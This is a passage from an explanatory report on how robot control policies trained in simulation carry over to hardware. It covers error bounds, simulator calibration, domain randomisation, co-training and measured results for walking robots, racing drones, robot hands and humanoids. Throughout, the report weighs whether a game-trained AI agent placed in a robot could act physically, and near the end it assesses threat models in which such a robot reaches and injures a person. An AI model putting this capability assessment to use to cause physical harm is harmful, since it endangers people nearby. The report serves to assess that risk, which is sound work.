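The formula assumes the worst case. At each step, the real robot has at most a chance ε of ending up somewhere the simulator did not predict. If that happens, the policy can lose at most all the reward it could still earn, which is R ÷ (1 − γ). Adding up this risk over all future steps, with later steps discounted, gives the other factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

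With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 99, and the largest possible value is 100. Under this bound, a policy worth 100 in simulation could be worth only 1 in reality, even though the simulator misplaces no more than 1% of the probability at any step.

Lobel and Parr show that this bound is too loose, because it counts a robot that has already gone wrong as if it could go wrong again. The best possible bound is

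R ÷ (1 − γ) − R ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε))

which comes to about 49.7 with the same numbers. A simple case reaches it exactly. Imagine a robot that earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. In simulation it never falls, so its value is 100. In reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up again, which makes its value about 50.3.

So the theory guarantees about half the simulated value for this one policy. The guarantee is much weaker for choosing a policy, because by Lobel and Parr's argument, the policy that is best in the simulator could fall short of the best real-world policy by as much as twice their bound, or about 99.5 points out of 100.

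An ε of 0.01 is also very optimistic for a physics simulator. If the simulator predicts one exact position for a block and the real block stops a millimetre away, the predicted and real outcomes do not overlap at all, so ε is 1. The robot may easily correct a millimetre at the next step, but total variation does not depend on how far apart the two positions are. Worst-case theory is therefore of little use for predicting whether a given robot will work, and only an experiment can show that. NVIDIA likewise advises robot developers never to assume that a policy will "just work" on hardware.

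### Making the simulator more accurate

The most direct remedy is to measure the robot and adjust the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. They send the real robot a series of commands and record how it moves. They then replay the same commands in the simulator and calculate the mismatch:

replay error = average over time of (distance between simulated state and real state)²

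Engineers adjust the simulator's masses, friction, delays and other settings until its motion matches recordings of the real robot as closely as possible. The recordings have to include movements that these settings affect. Engineers can learn little about how quickly a motor can respond from slow motion through empty air, or about friction from a grasp that never slips. Some combinations of settings are still hard to tell apart, because a strong motor with a heavy load can move much like a weak motor with a light one.

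Adjusting a simulator's settings also cannot make up for a missing part. In a hypothetical example from the Shanghai team, robots open office drawers in simulation but stall at the real ones, which have a soft-close damper that the simulated drawers lack. Engineers would have to add a damper to the simulation before they could measure how strong it should be.

Motors are hard to describe with a formula, so engineers often train a neural network to imitate them. They record the commanded positions and the force that each motor delivered, and train the network to predict the force from the command and the recent history. They then replace the simulator's ideal motor with this network and train the robot's policy in that simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues used this method in an influential 2019 study of a four-legged robot.

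Other learned corrections cover the whole body. ASAP, a method tested on the Unitree G1 humanoid, begins with a policy trained in an ordinary simulator. The researchers run this policy on the real robot and record its motion. They then train a second network to alter each action in the simulator so that the simulated body moves as the real one did, and continue training the policy in the corrected simulator. They report that ASAP reproduced agile movements more accurately than either system identification or random variation of the simulator. But a correction can fit the recordings for the wrong reason, such as compensating for a badly calibrated sensor, and may then fail at speeds or loads that the recordings did not include.

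Engineers can also rebuild a real place in simulation. They scan or film it, reconstruct its shape and appearance, and add properties a camera cannot record directly, such as an object's weight or surface friction. The Shanghai team report that policies trained only on one kind of reconstructed image succeeded in about 86% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

AI agents now do some of this work. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), a Shanghai team had agents rebuild a robot's workspace from video, using the robot's known dimensions to set the scale. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then wrote a control program and tested it in the rebuilt scene. The team reports that 10 of 18 tasks succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the real robot arms. The team's Video2World tests whether agents can rebuild both a scene and the task performed in it. A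 rebuilt scene can look right but still not work, for example if a drawer does not open. GPT-6 Astra recovered object shapes more accurately than any other agent tested, but only about 11% of its attempts produced a successful task.

Training on varied scenes may work better than training on a faithful copy of the real one. In another experiment that the Shanghai team describe, researchers trained policies on "digital cousins", which are varied scenes that keep a real scene's layout and the ways its objects can be handled. These policies succeeded in 90% of trials in the original scene, compared with 25% for policies trained on a single faithful copy.

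### Training for a simulator that is still wrong

Domain randomisation deliberately uses this benefit of variety. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Before each simulated attempt, the training program drew new physical settings at random. It varied 95 numbers, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The policy did not receive these values, so it had to learn behaviour that worked without them.

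In mathematical terms, ordinary training maximises a policy's expected reward in one simulator. Domain randomisation maximises an average over many:

E[J(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ

Here π is the policy, μ is one full set of simulator settings, and J(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward under those settings. The distribution ρ determines which settings the program draws and how often, and E means the average over those draws.

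Suppose engineers train with low, medium and high friction in equal shares. One policy scores 100 points at medium friction and 20 at each of the other levels, an average of about 47. A more cautious policy scores 70 at every level. Training at medium friction alone would favour the first policy, but training at all three levels favours the cautious one because its average is higher. If the real friction turns out to be medium, the robot scores 30 points fewer than it would have with the first policy.

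The same method works for images, where the program varies lighting, textures and camera positions. In either case, engineers must choose how far to vary each setting. Narrow ranges may exclude real-world conditions, and very wide ranges produce an overly cautious policy. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated this choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their algorithm widens a range once the policy performs well enough within the current one, so training becomes harder as the policy improves. SimOpt instead records real trials, shifts the ranges until simulated runs resemble them, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

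However, randomisation can only cover the settings that engineers choose to vary, as *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) points out. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, adds that randomisation varies numbers within a fixed physics engine, whose basic assumptions may be false. For example, a simulator that treats a sponge as rigid will still do so whatever weight the sponge is given.

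Another remedy uses information that is available in a simulator but not to a real robot, such as the exact friction of the ground. Engineers first train a "teacher" policy that receives this privileged information, which makes the task easier to learn. They then train a "student" policy to choose the same actions using only the readings that real sensors can provide, and install the student on the robot.

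If the student only copies recordings of the teacher, its small mistakes compound, as they do for a cloned game agent. In the standard analysis, a chance ε of error at each step can reduce performance over T steps by an amount proportional to εT². Training can avoid much of this loss by letting the student act and teaching it the action the teacher would take in each situation it reaches. The loss then grows roughly with εT, multiplied by a factor for how hard it is to recover from one wrong move. A simulated teacher can supply millions of these corrections, whereas people find it difficult to say what a robot should have done when they were not controlling it.

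A policy can also adjust to the real world as it moves. If a robot pushes a puck and the puck hardly moves, the puck is probably heavy or the table is rough. Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory of recent states and actions so it could respond to such evidence. Rapid motor adaptation, a method developed for walking robots, splits training into two steps. First, a policy learns to walk in simulation using a short code that summarises the true conditions, such as the load on the robot's back. Then a second network learns to estimate this code from the robot's recent movements. On the real robot, the policy uses this estimate in place of the true code. The weights of both networks can stay fixed because the policy changes its behaviour as the estimate changes.

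Engineers combine these methods with simpler precautions, such as penalizing sudden changes of action during training or running the robot slowly at first, so that delays and errors in the simulated physics have less effect.

### When a cruder simulator works better

For some tasks, more realistic physics in simulation has made transfer to hardware worse. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained policies to guide a four-legged robot through unfamiliar buildings to a goal. Each policy received depth images and the goal's position, and once a second it set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

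The researchers trained the policies in two simulations. In the detailed one, a controller converted each command into forces at the leg joints, and the simulator calculated the physics 240 times a second. The crude one had no leg physics and moved the body directly to where the command would take it, or left it in place if the move would cause a collision.

They then tested the policies on Spot, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, in a furnished office lobby that had not appeared in training. Policies from the crude simulator reached the goal in all 15 runs. Policies from the detailed simulator succeeded in 40% or about 67% of runs, depending on which of two simulation programs was used to train them. A typical run took about 26 commands with the crude simulator's policy and 108 with the worse of the detailed simulator's policies, which often got stuck near obstacles.

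Much of the result comes from speed, because the simulator ran so much faster without leg physics that a policy gained about ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The policies trained with leg physics also seem to have adapted to the quirks of their simulated legs. They tended to command slow movements, possibly because the simulated robot became unstable at higher speeds, though the real one did not. When the researchers moved one such policy to the other simulation program, its success rate fell from about 50% to 22%, even though both programs used the same physics engine.

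The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, since the policies differed in both experience and physics, and 15 runs in one lobby is a small test. But it does suggest that simulating a detail realistically helps only if the policy has to deal with that detail. Spot's manufacturer supplied a walking controller, so the navigation policy never had to keep the robot upright. Truong and colleagues accept that walking and skilled work with the hands still need accurate physics.

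Researchers used 6,000 samples to measure the difference between the speed they commanded and the speed the Spot robot reached. Adding similar errors to the crude simulator made the robot's routes more efficient.

The crude simulator resembles a video game in that each command moves the whole body, without the policy having to control the legs. That makes navigation one of the more plausible skills to transfer from a game agent to a robot. But the resemblance is limited, because Truong and colleagues trained on more than a thousand scans of real interiors, with a simulated camera and speed limits chosen to suit the robot.

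### Training on simulated and real data together

For tasks that involve cameras and handling objects, engineers often train one policy on both kinds of data. They usually have a few real demonstrations and thousands of simulated ones, and choose a weight w between 0 and 1 to balance them:

total error = w × error on real data + (1 − w) × error on simulated data

The Shanghai team cite one study in which adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38% on average. In another, about pushing objects on a table, simulated data raised the success rate two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the benefit levelled off unless the researchers also collected more real data.

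Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, investigated why this works. They trained policies with different values of w on three tasks: fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away. Each task had 50 real demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones. In other experiments, they replaced the real world with a second, altered simulator so that they could change its appearance and physics separately.

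Before choosing an action, a policy converts its camera images and other readings into a list of numbers, called a representation. Lei and colleagues measured how far the representations of simulated scenes were from those of real scenes. In most settings, policies that placed the two closer together succeeded more often, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. To test whether this closeness helped cause the success, they trained some policies to push the representations apart. Average success in the simulated tests fell from 52% to 47%, a modest drop in the direction they expected.

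Yet the policies represented simulation and reality differently enough that a small classifier could identify which of the two a scene came from, using the representation alone, with almost perfect accuracy. This difference turned out to be useful. When the researchers gave the target world different physics but a similar appearance, the policies did worse on two of the three tasks than when both differed, apparently because they had too little information to identify which physics applied.

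Joint training therefore helps when the policy represents similar simulated and real situations in similar ways but still distinguishes between them. The similarity lets it use actions from the large simulated collection, and the difference lets it adjust those actions to real objects. If the two representations are too far apart, the policy learns nothing about the real task from the simulated demonstrations, and if they merge completely, it may choose a simulated action that fails in reality. In the researchers' small mathematical model of the process, the arrangement of the representations accounted for about half of the variation in error and the weight w for about a fifth, but these shares may not hold for robots.

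Lei and colleagues then used the explanation to design a better method. They labelled each example as simulated or real, and trained the rest of the representation to be similar across the two. On the physical robot, policies trained on real data alone succeeded in 25 of 90 attempts. Policies from ordinary joint training succeeded in 30 to 41, depending on w, and those from the new method in 43 to 52. The study reports higher averages, but they use the best value of w for each task, chosen after the tests.

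The order of training matters as well. In the tests with two simulators, Lei and colleagues compared joint training with training on the source simulator first and then fine-tuning on target data. Joint training did better on all three tasks and succeeded more than twice as often on one of them. Fine-tuning a finished game agent on a robot would follow the weaker approach, although three tasks are too few to conclude that the same holds for large models with much broader training.

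### What the remedies need from the real world

| Remedy | Real-world data it needs |
|---|---|
| Fitting the simulator | Recorded movements of the robot |
| Learned motor models | Commands and forces recorded from its motors |
| Learned corrections | Recorded runs of an early policy on the robot |
| Rebuilding real scenes | Scans or video of the place |
| Domain randomisation | None in principle, though measurements help to set the ranges |
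| Teacher and student | None, but engineers need a simulator of the robot |
| Adaptation from recent history | None for training; sensor readings once the robot is running |
| Joint training | Real examples of the task, usually demonstrations |

Reports of zero-shot transfer can obscure some of this work. The term usually means that nobody trained the policy further on the physical robot. The Shanghai team point out that engineers may still have used real data to set the simulator's friction, rebuild a scene, train the vision system or choose which version of the policy to install.

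Larger models still need to be adapted to physical robots. For vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot actions, this typically involves calibrating the simulation, collecting demonstrations in the new setting and training the model further (*RoboBridge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system avoids the further training by having an AI agent revise a written procedure for the task, but the agent relies on feedback from real attempts.

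A game agent placed in a robot without adaptation would have had none of these remedies. Even those that need no real data require a simulator of the specific robot, and a commercial shooter doesn't model joint friction or motor delay, so training can't vary them. A ready-made walking controller like Spot's would handle walking, but the agent would still have to interpret real camera images after learning only from a game's graphics. It would also have to control a heavy machine that can't stop as instantly as a game character does when a key is pressed.

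## Which physical skills survive the move from simulation to hardware?

An agent controlling a robot can do harm only through skills that work on the hardware, and some skills transfer far better than others. Robot dogs can now cross logs and descend stairs at speed using policies trained entirely in simulation. Policies for handling objects are less reliable. In experiments from 2026, the best of them failed in 5% to 50% of real-world attempts, depending on the task. None of these policies were trained in a video game, so the results probably overstate what a game-trained agent could do with the same robots.

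### Walking, climbing and getting up

ETH Zurich's four-legged robot ANYmal has one of the longest records in this field. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained it in simulation to run and to get up after a fall, using a motor model learned from less than four minutes of recordings. In 2020, ANYmal crossed mud, snow and rubble without a camera, using a policy trained by Lee and colleagues that judged the ground from the movement of the robot's legs and body. In 2022, Miki and colleagues added sensors that map the terrain ahead, and ANYmal finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

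A later system, ANYmal Parkour, climbs and jumps using separate policies for different obstacles and another that chooses among them by sight. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, point out that the system works only on the kinds of obstacle its separate policies were trained on. They wanted a single policy that could cross varied ground at high speed. They used HOUND, a 45-kilogram robot dog built at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST).

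HOUND's training began with an optimisation program that calculated how a very simplified body, moving only forwards, backwards, up and down, could trot or bound across flat ground. The program produced 180,000 short motions, about 15.5 hours of movement, in eight minutes, not including the time needed to train the robot. A network then learned which motor forces go with which movement.

Reinforcement learning came next, in a simulator with stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps of up to 1.5 metres and steps of up to 90 centimetres. The policy chooses between trotting and bounding twice a second. A hundred times a second, it also picks a movement for the pretrained network to produce and adds a correction of its own for each joint:

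torque = pretrained torque + 80 × (resting angle + 0.2 × correction − measured angle) − 2 × joint speed

Apart from the pretrained torque, this is the same spring-and-brake rule that drives the Unitree G1 humanoid. The pretrained network supplies most of the force when HOUND runs on flat ground, but the correction contributes much more when it jumps a log, because the calculated motions included no logs.

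Finally, a student network learned to work from a depth camera and a laser scanner instead of the simulator's exact map of the ground. Kang and colleagues then ran the policy on the real robot without further training. HOUND covered 1.1 kilometres of a university campus, including stairs, grass and ramps, and 340 metres of forest trail with roots and fallen trees. It briefly reached 6 metres per second while jumping down three steps. When one of its legs broke during a walk, the policy shifted force between the two sources and the robot kept its balance, although training never included a broken leg.

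The real robot still had problems that had not appeared in simulation. Hard landings shook the laser scanner with more than ten times the force of gravity, which corrupted its readings and sometimes shut it down. The team solved this with a 3D-printed shock absorber. They also rewarded more natural and cautious movement during training. The simulated robot did not need this, but it helped keep the real one stable.

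Researchers have to count attempts to learn how often a robot fails, because distances and top speeds only show what it can do. In locomotion, they often do most of this counting in simulation. For example, in simulated tests of HOUND's gaits across different terrains and speeds, the policy that switched between gaits scored best in 44% of comparisons, against 32% for bounding alone and 24% for trotting alone.

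*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) reports a result similar to HOUND's. Its robot dog crossed a 0.7-metre gap, wider than any in its training, at 1 metre per second, and got over a 21-centimetre obstacle at the same speed. The policy therefore worked slightly beyond the conditions it was trained on, at least for gaps.

RAIBO2, another KAIST robot dog, ran a full marathon on one battery charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds, Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*. It learned its gait through reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards for setting its feet down softly and for avoiding slips and overheating. The marathon was a long test of that gait, requiring more than 80,000 steps if each step covers half a metre. But RAIBO2 had no software to interpret the road ahead, and a person steered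 it by remote control throughout.

Balancing is harder for humanoids because they stand on two feet with most of their weight high up. Even so, Luo and colleagues' G1 controller imitated human motions almost as reliably on the real robot as in simulation. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) trained a G1 in simulation to soften its impact when it fell and to stand up again, first on flat floors and then on uneven ones. A teacher policy trained in 4,096 simulated environments at once. A student policy that used a depth camera then learned the teacher's behaviour and ran on the real robot with no fine-tuning.

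Krywko reports that humanoid robots have beaten Usain Bolt's time for 100 metres. A race result alone is weak evidence about how well skills transfer from simulation, because it depends on motors and batteries as well as training, and a sprint track has no obstacles.

### Racing drones

The best-known win by a simulation-trained policy over people was in drone racing. According to *MonoRace* (2026), a system called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races in 2022. Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2023). It won 15 of its 25 races against three champions.

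Swift's transfer to hardware was not zero-shot, because its training used data from real flights. Its developers first trained the policy in simulation, then briefly flew the real drone in the arena where the race would be held, while a ring of cameras recorded its exact position. They compared this record with the drone's own estimate of its position and with the simulator's prediction of its motion. They then added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further.

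*On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that can race without recordings of its exact position. It outperformed professional pilots in an arena with position-tracking cameras. In an arena without them, where exact positions weren't available to fine-tune its control or its estimate of its location, it was competitive with a champion. The missing data may explain some of the difference, but the opponents also differed, so we can't tell from these two results how much the data helped.

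In April 2025, teams from around the world entered autonomous drones in a public contest in Abu Dhabi with a million-dollar prize pool. The best drones then raced the best human pilots from a parallel event, including champions, in a knockout tournament. The drone described in *MonoRace*, which sees through a single camera, won the tournament.

Drone racing suits simulation because a drone in flight doesn't touch other objects. Nearly all the forces on it come from gravity, its four propellers and air resistance, and engineers can measure most of these in advance. The policy also learns a particular course, with gates in known places. Following a person through an unfamiliar building would require the same fine control of the propellers, but also skills that racing doesn't teach.

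### Turning an object in the hand

A skill can transfer to hardware and still become much less reliable, as it did with OpenAI's robot hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted how many turns of a block the hand completed in a row before dropping it or getting stuck, up to a limit of 50. The median was 50 in simulation but 13 on the real hand, even with domain randomisation in training and cameras tracking the block's exact position.

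A year later, Akkaya and colleagues had the hand solve a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them. Scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo ended in success 60% of the time, and the hardest ones, which took 26, only 20% of the time. The individual movements were much more reliable than this sounds. If each rotation succeeds with probability p, and the chance of failure is the same every time, then

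p²⁶ = 0.2, so p ≈ 0.94

A robot hand could turn a face of a Rubik's cube correctly 94 times out of 100 and still fail to solve four in five of the hardest cubes, because each solution takes many turns in a row and dropping the cube ends the attempt. A walking robot also takes many steps in a row, but it can often recover from a bad one.

### Walking to a bowl and picking it up

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison between simulation and hardware. It trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to use cameras on its head and wrist to find a bowl, walk over and lift it. All training was in simulation, across about 150,000 different indoor scenes, with domain randomisation.

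The new policy did not have to learn to balance, because the controller that Luo and colleagues had already trained turns its walking commands into leg movements. The policy outputs 15 numbers ten times a second, which set the walking speed and direction, the height of the body, the angles of the waist and right arm, and the gripper. Researchers can now reuse walking as a component while they work on something else. *GRAIL* (2026), for example, uses the same controller in a similar way, with one camera-based policy for picking up objects and another for climbing stairs, and both ran on a real G1.

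Rayyan and colleagues first trained their policy to copy a script that could read the bowl's exact position from the simulator. With 5,000 demonstrations, the policy fetched the bowl in 40% of simulated tests. The success rate rose to 67% with 50,000 demonstrations and was the same with 150,000. The script moved through fixed phases (walking, reaching, descending, closing the gripper and lifting). The policy had no access to the signal that triggered each phase change, so it often tried to grasp the bowl from too far away.

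Reinforcement learning fixed much of this. The training program ran eight attempts from an identical starting position and gave each a reward of 1 for fetching the bowl or 0 for failing. It then scored every attempt against its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These scores replace the raw reward in training. A group in which every attempt has the same outcome provides no training signal, so the program discards it. The method requires every attempt to start from exactly the same state, which is easy in a simulator but practically impossible with a real robot.

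Rayyan and colleagues then tested the policies on the real G1 with no real training data:

| Policy | Grasp only, simulation | Grasp only, robot | Walk and grasp, simulation | Walk and grasp, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the script | 75% | 16 of 22 | 67% | 17 of 30 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 79% | 17 of 22 | 83% | 22 of 30 |
| Copying, with a different image network | 58% | 1 of 12 | 42% | 0 of 10 |
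| Copying, with fixed joint targets | 62% | 2 of 12 | 45% | 0 of 10 |

The best policy's success rate fell from 83% in simulation to 73% on the robot. With only 30 real attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The standard error of a success rate p over n attempts is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which is about 8 percentage points for the robot and 4 for the 100 simulated tests. Together they give the difference a standard error of about 9 points, nearly as large as the difference itself.

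Of the two altered policies, one used a different pretrained network to process the camera images, and the other output absolute joint angles instead of changes relative to the current ones. Each succeeded in more than 40% of simulated walk-and-grasp tests but failed all ten real ones. If either had kept its simulated success rate on the robot, the chance of ten straight failures would have been below one in 200. The simulated results showed that both policies were mediocre, but not that they would fail completely on the robot.

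The successful policy fetches only bowls. A version trained on many kinds of object reached 62% in simulation. On the robot, it fetched several kinds but was noticeably less robust than the bowl policy. The walking controller also stays fixed, so the robot can't brace itself against a heavy load or widen its stance to reach further.

### Practising in generated worlds

*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to build varied virtual scenes, which take time to build by hand. Given a task such as putting a pen in a holder, a language model produced a layout of objects. A 3D generator then made the objects and assembled them into a scene with working physics. The team produced 100 scenes this way.

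The policy first learned to copy real-world demonstrations from BridgeData V2, a large public collection of recordings from a small robot arm, most of which show the arm picking something up and putting it elsewhere. After this stage, the policy succeeded in 9.7% of attempts in the generated scenes. Five days of reinforcement learning on eight graphics processors raised its success rate to 79.8%.

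Choi and colleagues tested a policy on a real WidowX arm before and after reinforcement learning, with 120 attempts each time across 12 scenes. It succeeded in 26 attempts (21.7%) before reinforcement learning and 90 (75%) after. With a screwdriver, an object absent from the generated scenes, the policy went from failing every attempt to succeeding in five of ten.

In simulation, training on more varied scenes made policies much more successful in unfamiliar ones. Policies trained on a single generated scene succeeded in 94% of attempts there but only 53% in unfamiliar generated scenes. Training on 50 scenes gave 80.5% in the training scenes and 78% in unfamiliar ones. Another policy, trained on three hand-designed scenes, reached 97% on those three and 36% on the generated ones. An agent that has mastered one game map may similarly have learned much that is useful only on that map.

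In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the physics simulator with a world model trained on recordings of real robots, and trained their policy inside it. The reward was a vision-language model's judgment of whether each simulated attempt had completed the task. Because the world model needs only a starting image and an instruction, the researchers could also start attempts from photographs edited to add clutter.

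They compared this with reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator built to resemble the same robot setup, and with copying real demonstrations alone. On the physical robot, each policy had five rounds of ten attempts at each task:

| Task | Copying only | Conventional simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
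| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The averages are 28.5%, 45% and 67.5%. The comparison favoured the conventional simulator in one way, because its policy trained in digital copies of the test setups while the world-model policy did not train on the four tasks. But the conventional policy completed most tasks too rarely to learn from a simple pass or fail, so the researchers had to give it partial credit. The two policies therefore differed in their rewards as well as their training environments.

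A world model built from real recordings also uses real data. Sharma and colleagues avoided practice on the robot, but someone had already moved real arms for many hours to make the recordings.

Mao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model*, got by with much less robot data. Their system takes one photograph with depth information, and a video generator produces a clip of the task being done. The system then rebuilds the objects in 3D, and a vision-language model guesses their weight and friction from what kind of thing they are. Inside this rebuilt scene, reinforcement learning adjusts a plan made by conventional software:

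action = planned action + learned correction

The resulting motions ran on a real arm without robot demonstrations of the tasks, and were more accurate than those of earlier methods that follow a generated video directly. Conventional planning produces much of the motion, and the learned part only has to correct the planner's mistakes.

### Skills written as programs

A skill can move from simulation to hardware as a program rather than a neural network. In *Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote skills as short programs with notes on how to use them. The programs call functions that exist for both the simulated and the real robot, such as getting a camera image or moving the gripper. Each robot has its own software for carrying out those functions, so the same program can run on both even if their arms are controlled differently.

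Three agents develop the skills in simulation. The first writes and runs a program using only information that a real robot would have. The second can inspect the simulator's exact record of what went wrong, but has to explain the problem in terms of what the first agent can observe. The third tests each proposed change in further simulated attempts and keeps it only if the results support it. The agents first build a library of small skills, such as grasping, and then learn to combine them into longer tasks.

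He and colleagues then froze the library and gave it to an agent running GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a real UR5e robot arm. The arm had no demonstrations of the tasks and no further training. In 20 attempts at each task, the results were:

| Task | No learned skills | Small skills only | Full library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Sort objects by colour or type | 35% | 80% | 85% |
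| Arrange cubes into an equation | 35% | 65% | 85% |
| Put an object in a drawer and close it | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Average success rose from 27.5% without the written skills to 78.75% with them. The arm, the model and the functions were the same throughout, so the skills account for the improvement. The agent learned in simulation how to use the robot, but other software already knew how to move it, and engineers still had to provide the perception and calibration for the real arm.

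### Why movement transfers better than handling

Rayyan and colleagues explain that simulation became standard for walking first because a walking robot usually touches the world only where its feet meet the floor, and a basic walking policy needs relatively few sensor readings. Handling objects involves contact that is harder to simulate, and training for it requires many different virtual objects and rooms, which take a lot of work to make.

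Walking and grasping tolerate different amounts of error. A foot that lands two centimetres off target will often still support the robot, and the next step can correct the mistake. A gripper that closes two centimetres to one side of a pen will miss it. Engineers can weigh and measure a robot's body once, but each new object has its own weight, shape and friction.

Skills that involve soft objects are harder to transfer. Six numbers describe where a rigid block is, three for position and three for rotation. A simulated cloth made of 1,000 points needs 3,000 numbers for position alone, and a camera captures only part of the cloth. The cloth's movement also depends on how the material stretches, bends and rubs against itself. Small errors in any of these properties can change how the cloth folds, so a policy may encounter shapes on hardware that did not appear in training.

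Recent results only partly support the idea that inaccurate contact physics is the main obstacle to moving skills from simulation to hardware. If it were, grasping should lose much more performance than walking. The bowl policy's grasp worked in 79% of simulated tests and 17 of 22 real ones (77%). The two altered versions were trained with the same simulated contact physics but nearly always failed on the robot, so their problem must have come mainly from how they processed images or expressed movements.

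Choi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They did not measure the arm's physical properties in detail, and found such measurements largely unnecessary as long as the simulated and real arms both moved accurately to the requested positions. In the world-model experiment, more realistic images may explain as much of the improvement as more realistic physics, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether video models represent physics accurately.

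Contact is still difficult when a task needs precision. In one of Choi and colleagues' real scenes, the arm had to place one teacup on another. The trained policy picked up the cup in all ten attempts but completed the task in only five. Across all 12 scenes, 18% of attempts involved poor execution, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object, and 7% involved a misunderstood instruction. Agent-written programs also have trouble with tight spaces. In simulated tests with moved objects, the skills that He and colleagues developed succeeded in 35.5% of attempts, while a rival system with a policy that reacts continuously succeeded in 40%. The gap came from tasks such as fitting a book into a narrow rack.

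The 50% success rate that He and colleagues measured on the real drawer task has a second explanation. The robot must open the drawer, put the object in and close the drawer again. If each stage works 80% of the time, all three will work about 51% of the time. Long tasks can therefore fail often even when no single contact is especially hard.

The 2026 results have narrowed the difference for picking up ordinary rigid objects, where the choice of camera processing and action format now matters about as much as the physics. They narrowed it much less for precise placement, and none of these experiments tested cloth or cables. The comparison with walking is also uneven, because handling studies usually count successes and failures on hardware, while several of the most impressive walking results are single long runs.

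In threat models that involve a body, a robot's ability to reach a person is therefore more plausible than its ability to handle one physically. A fast drone or a heavy robot dog may not need hands to injure someone. But the robots that moved best still depended on people or other software to direct where they went.

In the table, a skill is "zero-shot" only if its training used no real-world examples of the task. "Unreliable" means the skill succeeded in fewer than two-thirds of real-world attempts, or researchers reported it as clearly less robust. "Untested" means only that the skill was not tested in the experiments described here.

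| Strength of evidence | Skill | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Works zero-shot | Running, climbing and jumping on four legs | HOUND crossed 1.1 km of campus and 340 m of forest |
| Works zero-shot | Imitating human movements on a humanoid | 123 of 124 motions |
| Works zero-shot | Softening a fall and standing up on a humanoid | Ran on a G1 without fine-tuning |
| Works zero-shot | Walking to a bowl and lifting it | 22 of 30 attempts |
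| Works zero-shot | Moving and sorting rigid objects with agent-written programs | 85% to 95% over 20 attempts per task |
| Works with some real data | Racing a drone around a known course | Swift won 15 of 25 races against champions |
| Works with some real data | Picking up small objects and placing them elsewhere | 72% to 78% in two studies that used recordings of real arms |
| Unreliable | Solving a Rubik's cube with one hand | 60% for easier scrambles, 20% for the hardest |
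| Unreliable | Opening a drawer, putting something in and closing it | 10 of 20 attempts |
| Unreliable | Fetching many different kinds of object on a humanoid | Some successes, but less robust than fetching bowls |
| Untested | Handling cloth, cables and other soft objects | No real attempts |
| Untested | Choosing a route over long outdoor distances | RAIBO2 had a human driver, and HOUND's policy followed speed and direction commands |

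## Do tactics learned by self-play survive on real machines?

Of the robots described so far, only the racing drones had opponents. Tactics matter against an opponent. Here, a tactic is a movement chosen according to what the other player is doing, such as standing between an attacker and the goal. Game agents often learn tactics through self-play, so their closest physical counterpart is a robot that trains by self-play in a simulator and then competes on a real pitch or board.

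Researchers have built robots that play soccer and a tabletop game using tactics learned by self-play, and agents trained in simulation have flown fighter aircraft. Some tactics carried over to the real machines, but the movements they required often became less accurate. The soccer and tabletop teams that published their methods had all adjusted their simulators to match real equipment.

### DeepMind's miniature soccer players

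At Google DeepMind, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues taught a small humanoid robot to play one-against-one soccer. They described the work in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and *Science Robotics* published the final version in 2024. The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motorised joints. The policy set a target angle for every joint 40 times a second. In the main experiments, 14 cameras around the pitch tracked the ball and both robots, and the policy received their positions rather than camera images.

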